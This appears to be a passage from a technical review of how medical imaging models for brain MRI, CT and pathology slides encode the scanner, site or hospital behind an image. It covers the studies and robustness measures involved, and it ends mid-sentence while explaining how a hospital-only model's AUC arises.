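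The 71.5% comes from roughly 11,000 of the 35,320 scans, based on the researchers' counts. Their main analysis covered only healthy participants, and they cut two studies to about 1,500 people each because those studies were large enough to dominate the test.

Part of the accuracy came from differences between the studies' participants. One study scanned children of about ten, while another's participants were on average in their seventies. A classifier that used only age and sex was right 37.9% of the time. The one trained on brain measurements most often confused studies of similar people, such as the four collections of children and young people. It almost never confused the Human Connectome Project, which used a single site and a strict protocol, with another study. Its higher accuracy, 71.5%, could come from scanners or from other differences in whom the studies recruited. Wachinger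 and colleagues cite more direct evidence of a scanner effect from an Alzheimer's study that had standardised its imaging protocol, where a person's measured brain volumes varied roughly ten times as much between different scanners as between repeat scans on the same one.

Manufacturers are easier to identify than studies, partly because there are only a few. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) trained three neural networks to identify whether T1-weighted brain scans came from GE, Philips or Siemens scanners. The scans came from two phases of the Alzheimer's study ADNI, the Parkinson's study PPMI, and CALSNIC2, a Canadian study of motor neurone disease. As in the Cam-CAN comparison, they first removed the skull, corrected the shading, aligned the brains and standardised the brightness.

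| Collection | Scans | Share from the most common manufacturer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 1,638 | 35% | over 98% |
| ADNI2 | 865 | 36% | over 98% |
| CALSNIC2 | 545 | 75% | over 98% |
| PPMI | 528 | 44% | 93–96% |

The third column is calculated from the participant numbers that Kushol and colleagues list. Always answering "Siemens" would be right for three-quarters of the CALSNIC2 scans, so the same figure is less impressive there than in ADNI.

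Acquisition settings also differ by manufacturer. The flip angle, which is how far the radio pulse tips the magnetisation of the hydrogen nuclei, affects contrast between tissues. In CALSNIC2 it was 16° on the GE scanners and 10° on the others, and in ADNI2 it was 11° on GE and 9° elsewhere. A network could therefore identify GE scans from the flip angle. PPMI mixed several flip angles and both field strengths within each manufacturer, which may be why accuracy was lower there, although it was also the smallest collection. When the researchers plotted the scans using simple measures of image quality, the scans grouped mainly by manufacturer and then by scanner model, with smaller effects from field strength and flip angle.

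Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, trained a network to identify which of 41 sites a T1-weighted MRI scan came from. They pooled 1,880 scans from 12 studies, 46% from people with Parkinson's disease and the rest from healthy people. They trained on 80% of each site's scans and tested on the other 20%. The network named the right site 85% of the time. Accuracy was still 85% when they retrained the network after histogram matching, which adjusts the grey levels of each scan until their distribution resembles that of a reference image.

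Their third version of the data consisted of log-Jacobian maps, which contain no brightness values. These maps record the logarithm of the local change in volume at each voxel when software warps a brain to fit an atlas. A region that doubles in volume gets log 2, or 0.69, and one that halves gets −0.69. A network trained on these maps still identified the correct site 54% of the time.

These maps should mostly describe the shape of the brain. Age contributed significantly to the network's answers on the maps but not on the ordinary scans, while disease status and scanner type contributed significantly on all versions. But the alignment software can make errors that depend on an image's contrast, so the maps may carry some trace of the scanner. Souza and colleagues could not separate the effects of brain shape from those of alignment errors.

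As a control, the researchers shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites of 188 each. Accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance, so the test had no flaw that let the networks identify arbitrary groups. But shuffling mixes up the patients as well as the scanners, so the control doesn't show whether the networks recognised the real sites by their patients or their scanners. One common error was to name another site from the same study. Sites in one study usually follow a common protocol, which suggests that the networks were partly recognising the protocol.

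### The same probe on trained and untrained brain models

These researchers all trained a classifier to find site differences. In August 2026, Rahbar asked whether foundation models for brain MRI encode these differences without such training, and whether pretraining put them there. The data came from two autism research collections, ABIDE-I, with 546 people from six sites, and ABIDE-II, with 989 people from 15 sites. Rahbar used six of the ABIDE-II sites, none of them in ABIDE-I, for a like-for-like comparison. The scans included the skull, and Rahbar did not correct the shading or align the brains to a template, since someone applying a ready-made model might also skip these steps.

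The three models shared one architecture, SwinUNETR, and differed only in their weights. One was trained on about 41,000 UK Biobank brain scans, another on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. Each processes a scan in five stages. Rahbar averaged each stage's output over the whole volume, which gave 48 numbers per person at the first stage and 768 at the last. Rahbar then fitted simple probes to these numbers, using classifiers to predict site, sex and autism diagnosis and a regression to predict age. The probes were trained on 70% of the people and tested on the other 30%, and the main figures are averages over 50 random splits.

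The site scores below use the chance-corrected balanced accuracy described earlier, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | ABIDE-I, first stage | ABIDE-I, last stage | ABIDE-II, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Age, sex and diagnosis all scored much lower than site, with a best score at any stage of 0.41 in ABIDE-I and 0.55 in ABIDE-II. The age score is an R², so it is only roughly comparable. A small neural network improved on the simple classifier by at most 0.03, so a weighted sum of the model's outputs was enough to identify the site. With finer voxels, 4.6 times as many per scan, the site scores in the last two stages stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

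The untrained model was at least as good as the other two in both collections. To check that this was not due to one lucky set of random weights, Rahbar built untrained versions of three architectures, each with three sets of weights. On a subset of 331 people, the average site scores at the last stage were 0.97 for SwinUNETR, 0.92 for a vision transformer and 0.99 for a 3-D ResNet.

In the last control, Rahbar used no network, but shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and gave the 1,728 brightness values straight to the probe. It scored 0.95 for site, or about four mistakes in the hundred or so people it was tested on, compared with 0.33 for sex and an R² of 0.07 for age. Each voxel in the shrunken image is nearly 14 mm across, so the folds of the cortex have disappeared. The overall contrast between tissues, the shading from the coil and the way the head sits in the frame would remain.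 The outline of the head may also have helped, because the images still included the skull. It can't be essential to recognising a site in general, since Glocker and colleagues and Souza and colleagues removed the skull and still got high accuracy.

Random weights work well for this task because the network only has to preserve the differences between sites, and the probe learns to detect them. Each filter in an untrained network calculates a randomly weighted sum of neighbouring voxels. If one site's scans consistently have brighter white matter, many of those sums will shift in a consistent way for that site, and the probe learns which ones shift.

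### What the two controls change

Neither pretraining nor a neural network was necessary to detect the scanner differences. Rahbar reported 0.95 for the model pretrained on 41,000 UK Biobank brain scans, but also 0.96 for an untrained model and 0.95 for the shrunken image alone. Cleaner training data would not solve the problem, because the differences are already in each new scan that a hospital feeds to the model. Someone would have to remove them deliberately, and Rahbar found that doing this inside the network can reduce performance slightly on some tasks and a lot on others.

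The functional MRI results show why both controls are needed. The raw input, a table of correlations between the activity of pairs of brain regions, scored 0.81 for site. The score fell to 0.65 after one layer of random weights and to 0.36 after five, so testing only the last layer of the untrained network would have badly underestimated how much site information the input contained. The table also predicted age fairly well, with an R² of 0.51, but the first random layer removed almost all of that. Rahbar did not test a pretrained model on functional MRI.

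The controls matter for medical findings too. Rahbar compared both pretrained models with the untrained one on sex, age and diagnosis at every stage, a total of 30 comparisons. Averaged over 50 splits of the data, the pretrained model did better by 0.05 or more in one comparison, and the untrained model did better by that much in nine. On a single split, the pretrained model did better in five. The largest of those five advantages, 0.241 against 0.084 for autism diagnosis, shrank to 0.023 when averaged over the 50 splits. A researcher who used one split and no untrained control could have reported that pretraining helped to detect autism.

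The site comparison is limited evidence about pretraining because it covers only two pretrained models, both with the same architecture, and the scores are near the ceiling. Raw images already score 0.95, which leaves little room for pretraining to add anything. A harder test, with dozens of sites or with several sites using the same scanner model, might reveal that some kinds of pretraining make site differences stronger or weaker. In ABIDE-II, the CT-pretrained model scored 0.79 against 0.88 for the untrained one, a small sign that pretraining can weaken site differences.

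The result may also explain why models trained on pathology slides or photographs helped to identify X-ray manufacturers. Like random filters, these models may have preserved differences between manufacturers that were already obvious in the X-rays. Running the X-ray probe on untrained networks and on shrunken X-rays would test this.

### The scanner or the people

To see how much each site's volunteers contributed to the site scores, Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the models' outputs and reran the site probe. The score stayed at 0.94 for the brain-pretrained model, and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for the CT-pretrained model and from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained model. These three attributes therefore explain very little of the result.

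The adjustment can correct only for what the sites recorded. Head movement during a scan blurs the image and adds faint repeated edges, and some groups of volunteers move more than others. A site with more restless volunteers would have a recognisable fault in its scans that was unrelated to its scanner. Differences in health, head size or ancestry could also contribute. Rahbar names head movement as a possible factor and says that the question cannot be settled with ABIDE, because it has no scans of the same people at different sites.

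Some studies do scan the same people at several sites, and researchers call these volunteers "travelling heads". Rahbar cites one by Yamashita and colleagues from 2019, which used functional MRI and found that differences due to equipment and differences due to recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders studied. This is a reason to take recruitment seriously even where, as in ABIDE, the recorded attributes seem to matter little.

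Avci and colleagues used another such collection, ON-Harmony, in which ten healthy people were scanned on GE, Philips and Siemens machines at several clinical sites. They trained a network on nine people and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each person. On unharmonised scans, it identified the site correctly 79% of the time. Guessing among three manufacturers would be right about a third of the time. Because the same people were scanned at the different sites, the network could not have identified the site from their anatomy. The figure is imprecise because there were only ten volunteers, and it comes from one type of MRI scan, called FLAIR, but it is the clearest evidence in these studies that the equipment and settings alone are recognisable.

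### Reading the settings from an MRI scan

Identifying the site where an image was taken is a crude way to measure what the image reveals, because one site label covers dozens of settings. In July 2026 Avci and colleagues trained a model called MR-CLIP on the settings themselves, using 169,634 brain scans taken from 40,005 patients at two London hospital trusts between 2020 and 2022. They turned each scan's DICOM header into a sentence listing details such as the plane, manufacturer, scanner model, field strength, sequence, echo time and repetition time.

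The headers contained 21,660 different combinations of settings. Many of them differed by amounts that no one could see in the image, so the researchers sorted echo and repetition times into a grid of 20 × 20 bins and grouped scans whose binned values and other fields matched. That left 1,415 groups. MR-CLIP has one part that turns an image into an embedding and another that does the same for a sentence, and training brings together embeddings from the same group. For an item i, the penalty is

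L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

where zᵢ is the item's embedding, P is the set of other items in the batch from the same group, the sum over p runs through P, and the sum over a runs through all other items. The constant τ controls how sharply the formula punishes near misses. Suppose there is one matching item and one that doesn't match, with τ = 0.1. If their similarities to item i are 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.002. If both are 0.5, it is log 2, or 0.69. Because a group contains different patients and different slices of the head, the model can reduce the penalty only by ignoring anatomy and responding to the settings.

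Avci and colleagues tested the model on patients it had not trained on. It ranked a description from the right group first 66.0% of the time when given a single slice, and 78.7% of the time when it pooled the slices of a whole scan. Guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time if the 1,415 groups were equally common. In the reverse task, the model found a slice that fit a given description 90.9% of the time. This task is easier because many slices share the same description and any of them counts as correct.

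The researchers also froze the image encoder and fitted linear probes to predict the header information. Accuracy was 82.6% for the version that works on slices and 86.9% for the one that works on whole volumes. BiomedCLIP, a general model for biomedical images and text, reached 39.0% without further training and 75.5% after training on the same scans. The 39.0% is evidence that a model can contain some information about MRI settings without being designed to. Fitting the same probes to an untrained copy of the model and to shrunken images would show how much of that information is easy to read from the scans themselves.

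Some settings were much easier to predict than others. The probes almost never got the plane of the image wrong. For the whole-volume version, the average error was about 11 ms for echo time and 855 ms for repetition time, though the researchers suspect that the binning caused part of this. Errors of that size would still let someone distinguish the main types of scan, but not the Cam-CAN and UK Biobank protocols, whose repetition times were only 250 ms apart. A random forest still told those two studies apart almost every time, so a classifier can recognise two protocols without representing their settings accurately.

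Avci and colleagues removed the skull from the images for their main results. Leaving it in improved retrieval only slightly, and adding the patient's age and sex to the descriptions did not help the slice version at all. Both results are consistent with a model that responds mainly to contrast and texture within the brain.

Matching images to headers can also reveal errors in the headers. The researchers deliberately corrupted the headers of half the test scans and measured how well a poor match between image and sentence identified the corrupted ones. The AUC was 0.997 when they deleted the sequence and scanner fields and 0.976 when they put timings in the wrong units. Even small changes to the timings gave AUCs of at least 0.909. All of these tests used scans from the same two trusts that supplied the training data, so the figures may be lower at a hospital that has unfamiliar scanners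 or fills in headers differently.

### CT scanners and reconstruction kernels

There is less evidence for CT, and some of it is easy to misread. *Meta-CLIP* (Luo, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for chest X-rays and chest CT that uses header information during pretraining. It also reports how well a simple classifier could predict a CT scan's manufacturer, scanner model and reconstruction kernel from seven DICOM header fields, without any pixels. The mean balanced accuracy over the three was 0.774. One of the seven fields was the manufacturer, so predicting the manufacturer was trivial.

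The header results still show that CT settings depend closely on one another. Luo and colleagues used 47,149 scans from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT. Alone, the distance from the X-ray source to the detector raised balanced accuracy by 0.351 above chance, slightly more than the manufacturer's name (0.345). This makes sense because the distance is part of the scanner's design. However, the header recorded it for only 48% of scans. The diameter of the reconstructed image, which staff can adjust to the patient, added only 0.040. With 43 header fields instead of seven, balanced accuracy rose to 0.995.

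Luo and colleagues checked whether the same fields predicted disease. Averaged over 18 chest findings, the AUC was 0.593 with the seven fields and 0.724 with all 43. Scanner settings can be related to illness, for example because staff choose the dose partly by the patient's size. Luo and colleagues also warn that unrestricted header fields can reflect how common a disease is at an institution. They chose the seven fields partly because their link with disease was weaker.

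Their only evidence from the images concerns how embeddings cluster by dataset, which they measured with the silhouette score. For one scan, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to scans from the same dataset and b is its average distance to scans from the nearest other dataset. If a is 0.85 and b is 1, the score is 0.15. A score of 1 would mean perfectly tight, separate clusters, and 0 would mean no separation. CT-CLIP, an existing model that pairs chest CT with radiology reports, scored 0.153, and Meta-CLIP scored 0.121.

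Both scores are low, but a site classifier could still succeed. The silhouette score depends on distances computed from all of the embedding's hundreds of numbers, so a difference confined to a few of them hardly affects the score. A linear probe could use those few numbers to separate the datasets perfectly. Even perfect separation would be weak evidence that the embedding encodes the kernel, because the datasets also differ in their patients, scanners and hospitals. To test for the kernel itself, researchers could reconstruct the same raw measurements with a sharp and a smooth kernel and train a probe to distinguish the two versions. The probe would probably succeed easily, because the textures differ visibly.

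Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, suspected that acquisition differences were why their foundation model, VoxelFM, was poor at finding CT scans with the same abnormality. They had pretrained it on more than 137,000 CT studies. For each query scan, they ranked 100 other scans by how similar their embeddings were to the query's. Only one of the 100 had the same abnormality, and it was in the top ten 13.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Four other CT models scored between 10.5% and 13.2%.

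Moreno-Aguado and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the manufacturer, protocol, kernel, patient's characteristics and extent of the scan can dominate the embeddings, so that the most similar scans share their settings rather than their findings. Another possible reason is that a small nodule or a little fluid takes up a tiny part of a chest CT and has little effect on an embedding of the whole volume. Classifiers trained on VoxelFM's features for the same 18 findings had an average AUC of 0.870, so the features did contain information about disease. However, those classifiers used separate features for each region of the scan, while the search used a single embedding. Counting how often a scan's nearest neighbours came from the same scanner or used the same kernel would test the first explanation directly.

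### Sensor noise and the individual machine

Identifying a particular machine is harder than identifying its manufacturer or model. Forensic investigators face the same problem when they want to know which camera took a photograph. *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks* (2020) describes sensor pattern noise, which a digital sensor leaves in every image it takes and which is stable enough to identify the individual sensor. The paper found that even when someone has tried to disguise the source of a picture, a simple change to the identification method could still reveal the camera.

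Investigators usually smooth a photograph and subtract the smooth version from the original. The remainder contains the fixed pattern plus random noise that changes from one photograph to the next. Averaging the remainders of N photographs from one camera leaves the pattern unchanged and divides the random noise by the square root of N. If the random noise in one photograph is five times as strong as the pattern, the two are equally strong after averaging 25 photographs. The investigator then checks how well the remainder of a new photograph correlates with the average.

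CT detectors also consist of many small elements that differ slightly in sensitivity, so in principle the same reasoning applies. However, the detector's effect on the image is much less direct, because each voxel in a CT slice combines readings from many elements at many angles. An uncorrected fault in one element of a rotating detector tends to appear as a ring, and manufacturers calibrate scanners to suppress such rings. The reconstruction kernel then reshapes the remaining noise, so two scans from one machine with different kernels could have less similar noise than two scans from different machines with the same kernel. A convincing test of scanner identification would need several machines of the same model running the same protocol, with enough patients on each that a classifier could not rely on who was scanned.

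## Identifying the hospital and slide scanner from pathology images

A laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several scanners, so pathology researchers can separate the effects of the scanner from those of the patient more easily than CT researchers can. However, most of their evidence comes from comparing hospitals.

The differences between hospitals begin before staining, when staff either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, a preservative, and embed it in paraffin wax. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each method leaves its own artefacts. Freezing, for example, can leave small holes where ice crystals formed. Cutting, staining and scanning then add the differences in colour and compression described earlier. A scanner's optics and light source also affect sharpness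 and contrast, according to *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*.

Most of these studies use The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection of tumour samples with more than 20,000 digital slides and clinical and genetic data on the patients. Hundreds of hospitals and tissue suppliers contributed samples. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) counted 141 contributors of paraffin slides, 57 of which supplied only one type of cancer. A network could therefore narrow down the source of a slide by recognising the organ, without detecting anything about the laboratory.

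### Before and after stain normalisation

Howard and colleagues avoided that problem by training separate networks for each of six cancer types. They split each site's slides into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. For each site, they calculated the AUC for separating its slides from those of the other sites, then averaged the AUCs across sites. The average ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer.

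The sites also differed in their patients' age, ancestry and stage of disease. To see how much these differences could explain, the researchers trained a network to predict the site from clinical characteristics alone. Its AUC averaged 0.623 and was highest for colorectal cancer, at 0.781. The recorded differences between patients therefore account for only a small part of the result, although tumours can also look different in ways that no one recorded.

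The usual remedy for colour differences is *stain normalisation*, which recolours every slide to resemble a reference. One common method estimates the colour of each dye in a slide and replaces it with the reference's. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including converting the images to greyscale, and retrained the networks for each one. The AUC fell, most with greyscale, but its average stayed above 0.850 for every method and every cancer type. In breast cancer, Christiana Healthcare was the site that stood out most clearly before normalisation, and it still stood out afterwards.

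Texture is a likely reason why networks can still identify the hospital after colour normalisation. Howard and colleagues compared the sites on simple colour statistics, such as the average amount of red, and on texture, measured by how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together. Normalisation made the sites more alike on some of the colour statistics but had little effect on texture. Texture can come from the tissue, how it was cut, the scanner or the compression. The researchers sampled all slides at the same physical scale but did not test whether their networks detected compression.

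Howard and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on breast cancer slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They trained networks to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69 patients. They varied how much the targets differed biologically, by choosing more tumours without oestrogen receptors, and technically, by adding an artificial staining fault. The biological difference made the targets easier to find, but it mattered less as they added the fault to more of the targets. With the fault on all 23, the AUC was 1.00, and greyscale conversion, the most effective correction, lowered it only to 0.934. Howard and colleagues concluded that technical differences were the main reason networks could recognise sites. The experiment supports that, but the result depends on the strength of the artificial fault, and a faint one might not have outweighed the biology.

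### A network trained on cancer types

Dehkharghanian and colleagues tested whether a network trained for another task also learns to recognise hospitals. They compared two DenseNet-121 networks, one trained only on everyday photographs and the other, KimiaNet, trained to classify 30 cancer subtypes from TCGA slides. They cut about 55 patches from each of 8,579 slides, ran them through both networks without further training, and fitted a small classifier to the 1,024 features from each network.

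| Sites | Features from photographs | Features from KimiaNet |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 largest contributors | 70% | 86% |
| The remaining 117 | 53% | 75% |

These accuracies are averages over 30 random splits into training and test slides. Even with the photograph features, the classifier did far better than guessing, which would be right about 4% of the time with 24 sites of equal size. With those features, it identified slides from one supplier, Indivumed, almost perfectly, probably because they have a similar purplish colour whatever the organ. Both networks did worst on slides from Emory University. The researchers had treated a second Emory name in the records as a separate institution, which may have reduced the classifier's accuracy.

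KimiaNet might have had an advantage only because it recognised cancer types, which can indicate the site. To check, Dehkharghanian and colleagues repeated the comparison within each of the 30 cancer types. KimiaNet's features identified the site more accurately in every one, by 1 to 25 percentage points (14 on average). In squamous cell lung cancer, retraining just the last block of the network on cancer types raised site accuracy from 65% to 76%, and retraining the whole network raised it to 78%.

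The researchers concluded that KimiaNet uses the source of a slide as a shortcut for classifying cancer. Their comparison shows that its features contain more information about the site, but this could have other explanations. A network trained on any tissue slides might learn to represent stain and texture in more detail than one trained on everyday photographs. KimiaNet was also trained on TCGA, so its training data probably included many of the test slides. A pathology network trained on slides from outside TCGA would have been a useful control, as would an untrained network like those Rahbar used for brain MRI.

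They also tested image search, in which a pathologist looks for past cases that resemble a new one. They used KimiaNet's features to search a set of 40 slides for the five most similar to each of ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh. Of the 50 results, 43 also came from Pittsburgh, compared with about 12 expected by chance. This can happen whenever the measured distance between slides depends heavily on the laboratory, even if the network has learned no shortcut from diagnostic labels.

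### Medical centres in foundation models

Since 2023, most pathology research has moved from networks like KimiaNet to foundation models pretrained without diagnostic labels. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten public foundation models in January 2025. They chose five cancer types and five medical centres from TCGA so that each cancer came from at least three centres, and took 2,000 patches from 200 slides. A classifier that always guessed the most common centre, or the most common cancer, would be right 25% of the time.

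A linear probe identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the cancer type with 69% to 83% accuracy. Part of the gap arises because some patches contain too little tumour to reveal the organ. The centre accuracy may also be slightly inflated, because the probe could have recognised individual slides if the researchers divided the ten patches from each slide between the training and test sets. The paper does not specify whether they did.

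De Jong and colleagues also tested whether patches with similar embeddings tend to share a cancer type or a centre. For the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, they divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, and called this ratio the *robustness index*. Virchow2 scored 1.2, which corresponds to 24 neighbours with the same cancer type for every 20 from the same centre. The other models scored below 1, so a patch's neighbours were more likely to share its centre than its cancer type. On a two-dimensional map of Phikon-v2's embeddings, the patches clustered almost perfectly by centre.

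This grouping affected a classifier that labels a patch by majority vote among its nearest neighbours. The researchers checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from when the classifier confused breast and colon cancer. Patches of both cancers came from all five centres, so a fifth of these neighbours should share the patch's centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The effect may be smaller for other classifiers, which can give less weight to the features that encode the centre.

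### Computing a robustness score from neighbours

The ratio in the 2025 index has a weakness. A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre adds one to the top and one to the bottom, which pulls the score towards 1 without showing which of the two matters more. Many of the same researchers developed PathoROB, a benchmark published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, with a revised index that leaves such neighbours out. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind it, PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches covering 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out the calculation:

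1. Run every patch through the model and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. For one patch, measure the distance to every other patch as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, ignoring patches from the same slide.
3. Keep the k nearest patches.
4. Among these, count the ones with the same tissue class from a different hospital (SO), and the ones with a different class from the same hospital (OS). Ignore the rest.
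5. Repeat for every patch, add up the counts and calculate

robustness index = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS)

A score of 1 means that the informative neighbours always share the patch's tissue type, and 0 means that they always share its hospital. Suppose the patch is a tumour from hospital A and has the following nearest neighbours.

| Neighbour | Distance | Tissue | Hospital | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
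| 1 | 0.10 | Tumour | A | – |
| 2 | 0.20 | Normal | A | OS |
| 3 | 0.25 | Tumour | B | SO |
| 4 | 0.27 | Normal | B | – |
| 5 | 0.28 | Normal | A | OS |
| 6 | 0.35 | Tumour | B | SO |

With k = 5, the sixth neighbour is left out, so SO is 1 and OS is 2. If a second patch has three SO neighbours and one OS neighbour, the index for the two patches together is 4/7, or 0.57. A third patch whose five neighbours are all tumours from its own hospital adds nothing to either count, so the index stays at 0.57.

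Grisi and colleagues found that patches like the third one are very common. They tested 20 pathology models on the Camelyon part of PathoROB, which contains 20,400 patches of normal and cancerous lymph node from two Dutch hospitals. With k = 11, only 10% to 46% of the patches contributed to the index, depending on the model. The first informative neighbour typically appeared at around rank 149. Two models' scores could therefore be based on quite different patches.

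Their replacement, published in July 2026, searches outward until it has found the m nearest neighbours of each kind, however far away they are, and compares the average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

In the example with m = 2, the two nearest OS neighbours are at distances of 0.20 and 0.28, averaging 0.24. The two nearest SO neighbours are at 0.25 and 0.35, averaging 0.30. The margin is (0.24 − 0.30) / (0.24 + 0.30), or −0.11. It is negative because normal tissue from the same hospital lies closer to this patch than tumour tissue from the other hospital. Grisi and colleagues used m = 5. They calculated a margin for every patch, so they could report the median and the number of patches with a negative margin.

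### Results for 20 models

All 20 models made both the tissue type and the hospital easy to identify in the Camelyon patches. A nearest-neighbour vote had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour against normal tissue and 0.91 to 1.00 for the hospital, with chance at 0.50 for both. The median margin varied much more, from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. At a margin of 0.20, a tumour patch is 1.5 times as far from normal tissue at its own hospital as from tumour tissue at the other. At −0.44, it is only about 0.4 times as far.

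Virchow2 contains a hospital signature without being organised mainly by it. The vote identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.957, but for the typical patch, tissue had more influence than hospital on which patches were nearby. Still, 13% of its patches had a margin of zero or less. Across all models, this share ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L.

Thirteen of the 20 median margins were above zero on Camelyon. Models did better on PathoROB's other two main collections. Only one median was below zero on a TCGA set of four cancers, and none were on a set of oesophageal tissue. The models ranked similarly across the collections, so the margin seems to reflect a stable property of each model, though its size depends on the task and on how different the hospitals are.

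A simple site classifier would rank the models in almost the same order as the margin does, because the margin closely tracks how easily the hospital can be identified (a rank correlation of −0.94 on Camelyon). The margin's main advantage is that it also identifies the patches where the hospital has more influence than the tissue.

To test whether the margin predicts shortcut learning, Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise tissue from each model's embeddings. They began with training sets in which tissue and hospital were unrelated, then gradually strengthened the link until the hospital alone was enough to identify the tissue. Classifiers built on models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on balanced test images from the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 on images from new hospitals. A low margin therefore suggests that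 a classifier will readily learn to use the hospital if it predicts the label in the training data, but it doesn't show that a particular diagnostic model has done so.

Like any site label, a PathoROB centre label combines several causes, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique among them.

### One specimen on several scanners

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, researchers at the company Lunit isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines from five manufacturers at 40× magnification. They scanned the specimens again at 20× on one of the machines, which brought the total to 2,261 images. They then used the embeddings of five foundation models to train classifiers, on other slides, to predict mutations in EGFR, a gene that helps doctors choose a treatment.

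The *coefficient of variation* for each specimen is the standard deviation of the classifier's raw scores across the scanners, divided by the size of the average score. Averaged over 224 test specimens, it ranged from 0.324 for H-Optimus-0 to 0.450 for Prov-GigaPath. When only the magnification changed, it ranged from 0.116 to 0.174.

The coefficient of variation is hard to translate into a number of wrong predictions. Raw scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the coefficient is 0.2. Scores of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have the same standard deviation but a coefficient of 2, because their average is close to zero, the point at which the prediction changes. A few borderline specimens could therefore raise a model's coefficient considerably. The number of specimens whose predicted mutation status changed between scanners would be easier to interpret.

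The researchers also plotted the slides on two-dimensional maps. The slides grouped by scanner for four of the models but not for the fifth, UNI, even though its coefficient was 0.401, about the middle of the range. A two-dimensional map can hide variation that a classifier uses, so a plot without visible clusters is poor evidence that the scanner doesn't affect a model.

### Newer and larger models

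Several developers have released two versions of a model, so we can roughly compare old and new. Higher numbers are better in both columns.

| Older and newer version | Index, de Jong and colleagues | Median margin on Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow, Virchow2 | 0.93, 1.2 | 0.16, 0.20 |
| UNI, UNI2-h | 0.88, 0.93 | −0.03, 0.04 |
| H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 | – | 0.05, 0.08 |
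| CONCH, CONCHv1.5 | – | 0.20, 0.19 |
| Phikon, Phikon-v2 | 0.84, 0.74 | −0.20, −0.21 |

Newer versions have usually been somewhat better, but not always. GenBio-PathFM, one of the newest models (2026), was the most consistent. In each of the three collections, no other model matched or beat it on both the median margin and the average of the worst tenth of patches. BIFOLD also reports that Aignostics, a company that helped develop PathoROB, used the benchmark to show that its Atlas 2 model, released in January 2026, is among the most robust, though an independent test would be more convincing.

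Larger models tended to do better. All eight models with more than 600 million parameters had a positive median margin on Camelyon, while seven of the 12 smaller ones had a negative one. But CONCH, with 86 million parameters, tied for first place. H0-mini, which is the same size, scored 0.17, compared with 0.05 for H-optimus-0, the 1.1-billion-parameter model it was derived from. Grisi and colleagues also tested a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained only on photographs. Its median margin was 0.05, higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it was worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

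*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between training-data size and robustness among PathoROB's 20 models, whose scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Yet Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, had the lowest margin on Camelyon, while CONCH reached the top with about 21,000. CONCH learned from images paired with text, and BIFOLD lists such models among the best performers, along with larger models trained on more varied data. The variety of hospitals and the training method may therefore matter more than the number of slides, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. Existing models can also be improved. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the PathoROB index of every model it tested by 0.048 to 0.366.

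## How a recognisable hospital becomes a diagnostic shortcut

A network can use the hospital as a diagnostic shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image and the hospital is associated with the diagnosis in the training data. The first condition is usually met, because networks recognise hospitals very accurately. The second depends on how researchers put the data together. If two hospitals contribute the same proportion of sick patients, knowing the hospital does not help a network predict disease. If one contributes mostly sick patients and the other mostly healthy ones, a network can reduce its training errors just by learning to tell the hospitals apart. Even when both conditions hold, a network may not use the shortcut.

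### The AUC of a model that sees only the hospital

Suppose a model ignores the patient entirely. It gives every image from hospital A, where the disease is more common, the same high score, and every image from hospital B the same low score. Let p be the share of all diseased images that come from A, and n the share of all healthy images that come from A. The AUC compares a random diseased image with a random healthy one, which can turn out in three ways:

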